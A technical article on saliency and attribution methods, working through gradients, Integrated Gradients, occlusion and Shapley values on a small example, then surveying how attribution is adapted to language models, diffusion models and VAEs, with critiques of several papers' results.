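# Saliency and attribution methods for explaining the outputs of generative models

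## Attribution scores and generative models

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining a single output of a model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and produces an attribution, which is a set of numbers for how much each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) contributed to the output. When the features are pixels, researchers usually draw the numbers as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. The standard methods were first developed for classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed list of labels. Researchers now also apply these methods, with some adaptation, to generative models, which produce images or text, and to agents that draw their actions from a probability distribution.

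### The question behind the scores

A photograph classifier computes one score per label. An attribution explains one of those scores, the attributed score, written $f(x)$ for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline. They justify the baseline by noting that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. A neural network has no natural equivalent of the cause being absent, so the analyst chooses a baseline to represent it. For images the baseline is often a black picture, and for text an all-zero vector in place of the vector that represents each word.

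For a classifier, an attribution answers a fairly definite question: how much does each pixel contribute to the difference between the "fireboat" score on this photograph, $f(x)$, and the score on a black one, $f(x')$? If the contributions add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, the attribution has the property of completeness, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) call local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Without completeness, the numbers may still rank the pixels sensibly, but they can't be read as shares of the difference.

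Attribution scores describe the model, not the world. For example, a large score on the water around a boat is evidence that the classifier depends on water. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, which papers rarely state.

### Five methods on one small function

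A function of two variables is enough to show how the common methods differ. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1$$

at the input $(2, 3)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$. The score is $6 + 2 = 8$ at the input and 0 at the baseline, so a complete attribution has to divide 8. The lone $x_1$ term contributes 2, which clearly belongs to the first feature. The product contributes 6, and it needs both features. Everything the methods disagree about below comes down to that 6.

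The simplest method is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature moves slightly:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$. The two derivatives are $x_2 + 1 = 4$ and $x_1 = 2$, so the attribution is $(4, 2)$. These are slopes, so they need not sum to 8.

Multiplying each slope by the size of its feature turns it into an amount. This is gradient times input:

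$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, a practitioner would inspect the product of each coefficient and its input value, and Sundararajan and colleagues present gradient times input as the natural analogue for a deep network. In the example, gradient times input gives $(2 \times 4,\ 3 \times 2) = (8, 6)$, which sums to 14.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. It resets one feature to its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in the score:

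$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Resetting $x_1$ gives $f(0, 3) = 0$, a drop of 8. Resetting $x_2$ gives $f(2, 0) = 2$, a drop of 6. The attribution is again $(8, 6)$, which totals 14. On images, researchers usually slide a patch across the picture to occlude many pixels at once.

Both totals overshoot by 6 because both methods count the product twice. Setting either feature to zero removes the whole product, so each feature receives credit for all of it. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, generalize this by approximating the model with a polynomial around the input (a Taylor expansion) and examining which terms each method assigns to which feature. Moving from $(2, 3)$ back to $(0, 0)$ changes the score by $-8 - 6 + 6 = -8$. The $+6$ is the interaction between the two features,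 and neither gradient times input nor occlusion includes it. Occlusion includes the curvature in each single feature, which gradient times input leaves out. For $f(x_1) = x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 2$, occlusion gives the correct 4 and gradient times input gives 8. The two methods agree in the main example only because that function is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed.

Gradient times input is complete when $f$ is linear. It is also complete, relative to a zero baseline, for networks that use only ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero) and have no additive constants. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and for any function that scales this way the products $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$ add up to $f(x)$. Sarpong and Commey are therefore slightly too strict when they write that the method is complete only for linear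 $f$.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, removes the double count by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. In the example, it passes through $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ at that point is $3\alpha + 1$, which averages 2.5 over the line, so the attribution for $x_1$ is $2 \times 2.5 = 5$. The gradient for $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so its attribution is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The two attributions sum to 8, which equals $f(x) - f(x')$, because the integrals added over the features give the total change of $f$ along the line, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

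In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points, usually 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. With $n$ evenly spaced points ending at the input, the two sums in this example are $5 + 3/n$ and $3 + 3/n$. One point gives $(8, 6)$, the same result as gradient times input. A hundred points give $(5.03, 3.03)$.

Following the whole path also fixes a failure of the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire score. Integrated Gradients returns 1 because its path includes the rising part. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that multiplying the gradient by the input can also address this saturation, but that fails here because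 $2 \times 0 = 0$.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP framework applies it to features. Starting from the baseline, the analyst reveals the features one at a time in some order and notes how much the score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

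$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ have their real values. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Suppose there are two features. If $x_1$ comes first, the score goes from 0 to $f(2, 0) = 2$ and then to 8, so $x_1$ is credited with 2 and $x_2$ with 6. If $x_2$ comes first, the score stays at $f(0, 3) = 0$ and then rises to 8, so $x_1$ is credited with all 8. Averaged over the two orders, the credit is 5 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

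| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Occlusion | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The last two rows match partly by coincidence. Deng and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients divides a product term among its features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Both exponents in $x_1 x_2$ are 1, so the shares are the same. For $x_1^2 x_2$, Integrated Gradients would give $x_1$ two thirds and the Shapley value would give it half. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a larger difference, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and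 colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

Both methods have uniqueness proofs, but these do not settle the matter, because each proof holds only within a class of methods chosen beforehand. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that treat each feature as either present or absent, only Shapley values have local accuracy and two further properties. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients is similarly unique among methods that follow a path. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), other researchers then found counterexamples to the original claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, provides four new sets of axioms that do single out the method.

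The amount of computation required often determines which attribution method researchers use. Computing an exact Shapley value requires the score for every subset of the $d$ features. There are $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey regard the computation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one. Researchers therefore sample a limited number of feature orders or subsets and accept some error.

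### What the baseline changes

If the baseline in the example changes to $(2, 0)$ while the function and input stay the same, Integrated Gradients returns $(0, 6)$ instead of $(5, 3)$. The first feature receives nothing because it equals its baseline value, and the total to divide falls to $8 - 2 = 6$. Both results are valid contributions relative to their own baselines, so a reader must know the baseline to interpret either.

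On images, the choice of baseline can distort the attribution map. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is close to 255 for a white pixel and close to 0 for a black one. Deng and colleagues point out that the map will highlight white regions and neglect black ones even when the object of interest is black. One alternative is to use a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. Another is expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines from the training data.

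Shapley values and occlusion have a related difficulty, because both must define what it means for a feature to be absent. Substituting a baseline value creates mixtures such as $(2, 0)$ that may never occur in real data. Lundberg and Lee instead average the model's output over the values the absent feature could take given the features that are present, but their practical approximations usually assume that features are independent. When features are correlated, the two definitions give different Shapley values for the same model and input.

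With so many choices open, attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to differing baselines, paths and notions of absence. If they are right, disagreement between two heatmaps is weak evidence about the model unless the analyst has held those choices constant.

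### Faithfulness, deletion and insertion

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's computation depends on, rather than what looks plausible to people. A map that neatly outlines the boat may look plausible and still be unfaithful. Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used saliency methods produce maps that hardly depend on the model's learned weights. A complete attribution can also be unfaithful. In the worked example, $(0, 8)$ has the correct sum but gives no credit to the first feature, without which the score would be zero.

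The usual tests modify the input. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces features with baseline values, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the score after each replacement. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, so a faithful ranking should make the score rise quickly. The area under the curve summarizes each test and should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

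In the example, deleting $x_1$ first takes the score from 8 straight to 0, whereas deleting $x_2$ first takes it from 8 to 2 and then to 0. Inserting $x_1$ first gives scores of 0, 2 and 8, whereas inserting $x_2$ first gives 0, 0 and 8. Both tests therefore give better marks to methods that rank $x_1$ first, as all five do. Because the tests use only the order of the features and not the size of their attributions, all five methods get identical marks, including the two whose attributions sum to 14.

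Deletion tests have a similar problem to baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a picture with altered pixels can look unnatural, and that the model's score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like it. A steep deletion curve is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but that evidence gets weaker as the altered inputs become less like the training data.

### Models that generate their output

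Work on attribution beyond classifiers repeatedly deals with five kinds of system. One is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder network and a decoder network. The encoder maps an input to a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns a sample from that distribution back into an image or other data. To generate something new, a user draws the latent variables from a standard distribution and runs only the decoder.

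A generative adversarial network (GAN) also starts from random latent variables, which a generator network turns into an output in a single pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from real examples, while the generator learns to produce outputs that are harder to distinguish. In the basic design, fixing the latent variables also fixes the output.

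A diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it over many denoising steps until an image is left. Image diffusion models usually take in a text prompt through cross-attention layers, which compute a weight for each pair of word and image position. Some language models also use diffusion, filling in a whole masked text over successive steps.

An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole output is a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an output of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, it is

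$$P(a \mid x) \times P(b \mid x, a) \times P(c \mid x, a, b)$$

Each factor depends on the prompt and on every token already generated.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The agent's policy maps an observation to a probability for each action, and a stochastic policy samples the action from those probabilities. A stochastic policy has a short list of options, like a classifier, but draws its output at random, like a generative model. Many such agents also have a value function, which estimates the future reward they will collect from the current state.

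The formulas above apply to all of these systems once the analyst chooses a single number $f(x)$ to explain. The choice is obvious for a classifier but not for a generated output, partly because the output has so many parts. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, each with its own gradient with respect to every word of the prompt. An analyst can explain one pixel, one region, one token or the log-probability of an entire text, and there is no reason to expect the resulting maps to agree.

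Sampling also complicates attribution. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.6 to turning left and 0.4 to turning right, and the agent turns right. An attribution can use the observation to explain why turning right had probability 0.4, but not why that action was drawn. Sampling also makes deletion tests harder to interpret, because a model that generates again after a word is deleted may produce a different text by chance. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, recommends re-scoring the original output under the altered prompt, and treats generating a new output as a test of a different question.

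As Nguyen observes, each token that an autoregressive model generates is an output at one step and an input at the next, so the analyst has to decide whether earlier tokens can receive attribution or should be held fixed. If they are held fixed, the gradient of a late token's score with respect to the prompt captures only the prompt's direct effect at that step and misses its effect through the earlier tokens. The same issue arises in diffusion models, where the partly denoised images carry the prompt's influence from one step to the next.

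## Choosing what to explain in a sampled output

Nguyen argues that an attribution for generated text has no definite meaning until the analyst fixes the question it should answer. In Nguyen's example, a user asks a language model to translate "The dog is black" into French, and the model generates "Le chien est noir". The best clue that "noir" comes next may be "Le chien est", since a French sentence that begins this way often continues with an adjective. But the model wrote those three words itself, and a user who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from would expect the answer "black".

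### The five parts of the Attribution Contract

Nguyen's Attribution Contract consists of five choices:

- the score, which is the single number to explain, such as a token's logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability), its probability or its log-probability
- what stays fixed, meaning inputs that keep their real values throughout and cannot receive attribution
- the output, which may be one token, a longer span or a half-finished text
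- the generation process, such as left to right or by repeated denoising
- the eligible features, among which the method divides the score

In the local next-token setting, the score is $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens generated before it. Both the prompt and the earlier tokens can receive attribution. For "noir", Integrated Gradients gives most of the attribution to "Le chien est".

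The prompt-conditioned setting uses the same score but keeps the earlier tokens fixed. The baseline for these tokens equals their real value, so their factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the Integrated Gradients formula is zero, and the attribution concentrates on "black".

In the span-level setting, the score is the log-probability of the whole sentence, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and only the prompt is eligible for attribution. This score includes the prompt's whole effect on the sentence's probability, whereas the prompt-conditioned score leaves out the prompt's effect through the earlier tokens. For example, it leaves out the effect "dog" had on the adjective by leading the model to write "chien", a masculine noun that takes "noir" rather than "noire".

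Diffusion language models need other settings because they have no next token. Nguyen's example is a model that receives "The capital of France is" and fills in masked positions until "Paris" appears. State-level attribution explains one intermediate text in terms of the prompt and the earlier states. Denoising-stage attribution treats the steps as features. The analyst disturbs one step, runs the process to the end and records the change in the output's log-probability, to find the step that committed the model to Paris rather than another capital. Prompt-to-output attribution measures how much "France" and "capital" contributed to the final text. Nguyen defines these settings but does not compare them experimentally.

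Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a local next-token attribution as an explanation of the prompt's influence. Suppose a model summarizing a document invents a fact, and the attribution for the invented word falls mostly on the preceding words of the summary. This doesn't show that the document had no influence, because those words may have received attribution that would otherwise have gone to the document. Nguyen's remedy is to hold the earlier words fixed and attribute only to the document. This is better, but it still misses any influence the document had through the earlier words, as in the "chien" example.

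### How much the choice matters

Nguyen ran most of the experiments on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts language model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small "expert" networks. The model answered 120 factual questions from Natural Questions Open in at most 16 tokens each, always generating the most probable token. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

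When every token could receive attribution, 29% of it (in absolute value) went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question and 10% to the system prompt. The other 36% went to the chat template's formatting, much of it to a contentless marker at the start of the text. Longer answers would probably shift these shares, since there would be more earlier tokens while the question stayed the same length.

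Keeping the earlier generated tokens fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked by attribution. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63 (1 would mean identical), and the two top-five lists overlapped by 56%. Deleting the generated tokens from a local attribution therefore doesn't produce the prompt-conditioned one. In the local setting, the earlier tokens are interpolated from the baseline together with the prompt, whereas in the prompt-conditioned setting they are present along the whole path.

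Even for a single token, the choice of score changed the ranking. Rankings from the logit and the log-probability correlated at 0.57, from the logit and the probability at 0.62, and from the log-probability and the probability at 0.47. The gradients show why. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k$$

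A prompt word that raises every logit equally gets credit under the logit score but none under the log-probability. A plain gradient ranks prompt words identically under probability and log-probability, because at any single input the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_k$, which is the same for every word. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because it adds up gradients along a path on which $p_k$ changes, so the two scores weight points on the path differently. The figure of 0.47 is therefore partly a result of using Integrated Gradients.

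Completeness improved when the model's choice of experts was held fixed. As the input moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the router may switch a token to a different expert, which makes the output jump. The gradients don't capture this jump, so the attributions don't add up to the change in the score. On 60 of the questions, their sum was off by a median of 56% of the score change with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen froze the choice of experts at the one made for the real prompt, the median error was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

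Freezing the router's choices means that, near the baseline, the model uses experts that its router might not have picked. It also somewhat changes the total that the attributions divide. On Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model whose order of filling in tokens is fixed before attribution starts, the error generally fell as the number of steps increased, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the generation process.

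The incomplete attributions still ranked tokens usefully. They beat random orderings on 91% of target tokens in deletion tests and on 78% in insertion tests. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with these results (rank correlations of $-0.26$ and $-0.22$). Nguyen takes this as a reason not to reject an attribution for incompleteness alone. That seems right, although beating a random ordering is a weak test.

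These experiments cover only one attribution method, short answers and two main models. The large numerical errors on OLMoE may explain some of the reordering between settings, and comparing two step counts within one setting would show how much. Still, the gradient formulas and the "chien" example are enough to establish the main claim, and neither depends on OLMoE.

### Removing parts of the context

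ContextCite explains a response by the passages that the user supplied along with the question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split this context into $d$ sources, usually sentences. They draw a random vector $v$ of zeros and ones, delete the sources marked zero, and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original response given what remains. After many such draws they fit a linear model:

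$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution for source $i$. The left side is nearly the log-probability when $f(v)$ is small, as it is for most long texts. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on few sources. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

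Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. Deleting the sources ContextCite ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the response at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention weights, gradients or semantic similarity. This result is partly due to the test's similarity to the method, since both delete sentences and re-score the response. But because ContextCite works this way, its weights can be interpreted as predictions of the effect of deletion.

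In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) object that ContextCite is sensitive to redundancy. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds fall by 4 only if both are missing. Deleting one sentence at a time would give each an attribution of 0. ContextCite's random deletions give each about 2, which is more sensible, but a linear model can't show that either sentence alone would have been enough. Pramanik and colleagues also wrongly state that ContextCite works only on whole sentences and ignores the preceding output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also try single words as sources, and when a user selects one statement from the response, they score it given the response before it. In that case, ContextCite has the same limitation as the prompt-conditioned setting.

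Deleting a token also shortens the prompt and may leave it ungrammatical. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead treat the token as unknown. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, their score for prompt token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(r \mid p_{i \to w}) \, B(w)}$$

Here $p_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in position $i$, and $B(w)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $w$ there, given the rest of the prompt. The sum covers the entire vocabulary and requires only the model's log-probabilities, not gradients.

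Since the sum includes the real token, $A_i$ cannot exceed $-\log B(p_i)$. If the rest of the prompt makes "States" 99% certain in "the United States of America", its attribution is at most 0.01, however much the response depends on it. The score measures the information that a token adds to the rest of the prompt, which may be far less than the effect of deleting it.

### Passing influence through generated text

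CAGE, introduced in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), accounts for the indirect influence that the prompt-conditioned setting leaves out. It applies an existing attribution method to the prompt and all earlier output at every generation step. For each generated token or sentence, it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest into shares that sum to 1. It then passes the shares assigned to generated text back to the prompt.

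Suppose a prompt has two sentences, $a$ and $b$, and the model writes one intermediate sentence before its answer. The intermediate sentence depends 90% on $a$ and 10% on $b$. The answer depends 20% on $a$, 30% on $b$ and 50% on the intermediate sentence. Counting only direct influence, $b$ leads by 0.3 to 0.2. CAGE gives $a$ a score of $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$ and $b$ a score of $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$, which reverses the ranking. For longer outputs, with the shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence is

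$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where each power of $A$ accounts for paths with one more step.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct-influence versions of the same five base methods on tasks that require several steps of reasoning or retrieval. In deletion tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on arithmetic problems.

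The 40% average gain in Walker and Ewetz's abstract comes from a different measure, which checks whether attribution covers the relevant sentences of an arithmetic problem rather than inserted distractors. A relevant sentence counts as covered if its share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the relevant sentences split all the attribution equally. A map that scored every sentence equally, including the distractors, would therefore get a perfect score unless the distractors outnumbered the relevant sentences. They do not in the example the paper prints, so the deletion results are better evidence.

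A drawback of CAGE is that its shares always sum to 1, so the prompt receives full credit even for an answer that the model learned in training. ContextCite can instead give every source a weight near zero. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence rather than a direct account of the model's internal computation, and its linear, non-negative shares fit that description.

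### Explaining the next token

HETA, Jacobian Scopes and Noiser all explain the prediction of a single token in terms of the tokens before it. They differ in the score they use and in how they perturb the input.

HETA multiplies and adds three quantities for each earlier token $i$:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i \, (\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that leads to the target position, weighted by the size of the vectors that the attention layers pass along. $S_i$ measures how sharply the log-probability of the target token curves as the embedding of token $i$ changes, using the Hessian matrix of second derivatives. $I_i$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution shifts when the analyst masks token $i$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 by default. HETA mixes a score for a single target token with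 a score for the full distribution, and the attention term suppresses any token that receives little attention, regardless of how much masking that token would shift the distribution.

Pramanik and colleagues include curvature to detect influence that the gradient misses when it vanishes. Their example, $\log(1 + e^u)$ for very negative $u$, doesn't support this, because its second derivative is nearly zero there too. Masking would detect such an influence.

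HETA reportedly beats nine other methods on every benchmark, often by a wide margin, but at least one of the measures used has a problem. It scales the total attribution to 1, then subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from that on a relevant one, so it can't exceed 1. Yet the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. Either the definition or the numbers must be wrong, so the size of HETA's advantage on that test is unknown.

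In Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, the choice of score is explicit. Let $y$ be the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes all its logits, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The attribution is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

which is the largest movement of $y$ in direction $v$ that a small change to token $t$ can cause, relative to the size of the change. A single backward pass gives the score for every token. The direction $v$ determines the question:

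- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen token.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole next-token distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ scales up all the logits and makes the model more confident.

Fisher Scope is useful when many continuations are acceptable. For example, when the model translates a difficult line of Dante, an attribution for one candidate word would explain an arbitrary choice among several phrasings. All three scores are lengths and have no sign, so they measure how much a token matters, but not whether it supports or opposes the prediction.

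Liu and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens in passages from LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, and from a set of German-English translations. They then measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token for six models. The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Picking the best of each group after the fact somewhat favours the Scopes, because there were three of them and only two older methods. The margins were also often small. With the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on LAMBADA, the best Scope scored $-1.32$, gradient times input $-1.28$ and random deletion $-0.26$ (lower is better).

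Fisher and Temperature Scopes did at least as well as the token-specific methods in most combinations, even though the test measures only the target token, which neither method uses. This qualifies Nguyen's result, because a deletion test may show little difference between scores that order the prompt tokens differently.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and uses a binary search to find the largest noise level at which the model's top prediction stays the same. It then takes the smallest level found for any token and applies it to each token in turn. A token's attribution is the resulting drop in the probability of the original prediction. Limiting the noise this way keeps the altered inputs closer to text the model can handle than deleting tokens would.

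On six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, Noiser had the highest average faithfulness on all three datasets. The test masks random parts of each embedding in proportion to its attribution, which resembles Noiser's own procedure and may favour it. On one dataset, eight of the nine competing methods have identical scores, to four decimals, for two Gemma models of different sizes. This looks like a copying error, so the averages for that dataset are unreliable.

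Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave another language model only the top-ranked half of the words and asked it to complete the prompt. They present this as a test of plausibility. The second model may associate LeBron James with basketball whether or not the first model relied on his name.

### When only the text is available

Many commercial models return text without probabilities or gradients. To explain the outputs of such models, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train two networks in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. The first, a surrogate, learns from many prompts and responses to assign a low number, called an energy, to real pairs and a higher one to mismatched pairs. The second, an interpreter, then learns to select a small set of prompt sentences to which the surrogate assigns a low energy when they are paired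 with a chosen output sentence, while the remaining prompt sentences get a high energy. After training, the interpreter doesn't need access to the original model.

Rezaee and colleagues call the result observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence on the same topic as the output can score highly even if the model ignored it. ContextCite also fits a surrogate, but it fits it to the target model's behaviour on altered versions of the specific prompt being analysed. An analyst can therefore check the surrogate against further deletions from that prompt.

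The table places each method by the question it addresses.

| Method | Score | Eligible features | Earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a response or statement | Context sentences or words | Fixed |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Probability of the response | Prompt tokens | Fixed |
| CAGE | That of the base method, as shares | Prompt | Passes influence on |
| HETA | Next token's log-probability and shift of the distribution | All preceding tokens | Eligible |
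| Jacobian Scopes | Logit, distribution or confidence | All preceding tokens | Eligible |
| Noiser | Next token's probability | All preceding tokens | Eligible |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Surrogate's energy | Prompt sentences | Not used, except the target |

Nguyen describes the eligible features in CAGE as including all prior output. The graph does include all prior output, but CAGE assigns final scores only to the prompt. Generated text is therefore not held fixed, yet it receives no final credit, and the five-part contract has no clear place for that role.

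### Re-scoring a response or generating a new one

After changing the prompt, one can re-score the original response to measure how much less likely that exact text has become, or generate a new response to see what the model would have written instead.

Re-scoring the original response can give part of the prompt a larger or smaller attribution than regenerating the response does. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and adds "answer in one word", and the model responds "Paris". Without the instruction, the model may be more likely to answer in a full sentence, so the probability of the single word falls and re-scoring gives the instruction a large attribution. A regenerated response would still name Paris, because the instruction affects the form of the response but not its content.

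Suppose the prompt says that Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7, so she has 7". If an analyst deletes the purchase from the prompt and recomputes the probability of only the final "7", it will probably change little, because the original response still supplies the sum just before it. A new response to the edited prompt would probably say 3. Re-scoring the whole original response avoids this particular failure, because the deletion makes the "4" in the sum less likely.

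Regeneration is also difficult because the analyst must decide when two texts count as the same answer and must usually average over many new samples.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use both procedures. They compute ContextCite's attributions by re-scoring. In a separate experiment, they have Llama-3-8B answer again from only the highest-scoring sentences of the context, which improved its answers on two question-answering datasets. This shows that the selected sentences help the model answer well, but not that the original responses, some of which were wrong, depended on them. Someone investigating why a model produced a particular harmful response should therefore re-score that response, while someone deciding whether to remove a document from the model's context needs to see what it generates without the document.

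## Attribution through the latent variables of autoencoders and GANs

A language model gives each token a probability, which can serve as the score to attribute, but a VAE's encoder gives only unlabeled latent variables. To explain how a VAE represents a photograph, the analyst first has to build a score from those variables.

### A score for a concept

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, build the score from example images. For a concept such as "smiling", the steps are:

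1. Run the encoder on a set of images with the attribute and a set without it.
2. Subtract the mean latent of the second set from the mean latent of the first. The result is the concept vector $z_c$.
3. Take the dot product of $z_c$ with the latent $z(x)$ of the image to explain. This is the concept score, $S(x) = z_c \cdot z(x)$.
4. Differentiate the score with respect to each pixel, $M_i = \partial S / \partial x_i$, and draw the result as a saliency map.

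From step 3 onwards, the concept score replaces a class score, so any gradient-based method can do the last step. Brocki and Chung used Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU unit on the way back to the pixels, and Rectified Gradient, which discards a gradient unless its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold.

Brocki and Chung trained a VAE with 400 latent variables on CelebA, which has about 200,000 celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no annotations each, and averaged the latents of 2,000 images per attribute. For "smiling", Guided Backpropagation highlighted the mouth and chin, and Rectified Gradient highlighted the teeth and cheeks. A concept can also come from data without annotations. Using maps of gene activity in a slice of mouse brain, they averaged the latents of the 50 genes that correlated best with a gene known to be active in one tissue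 layer.

Correlated attributes, such as Brocki and Chung's example of heavy make-up and lipstick, are a problem because their concept vectors partly share a direction. If lipstick adds a vector $l$ to the latent, heavy make-up adds $m$, and 80% of people with lipstick wear heavy make-up, against 10% of the others, then the concept vector for lipstick is $l + 0.7m$. The map for lipstick will include the eyes if the encoder detects make-up there, even if lipstick alone has no effect on that part of the score. Brocki and Chung limited this problem by choosing attributes that seemed well separated.

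### The missing black square

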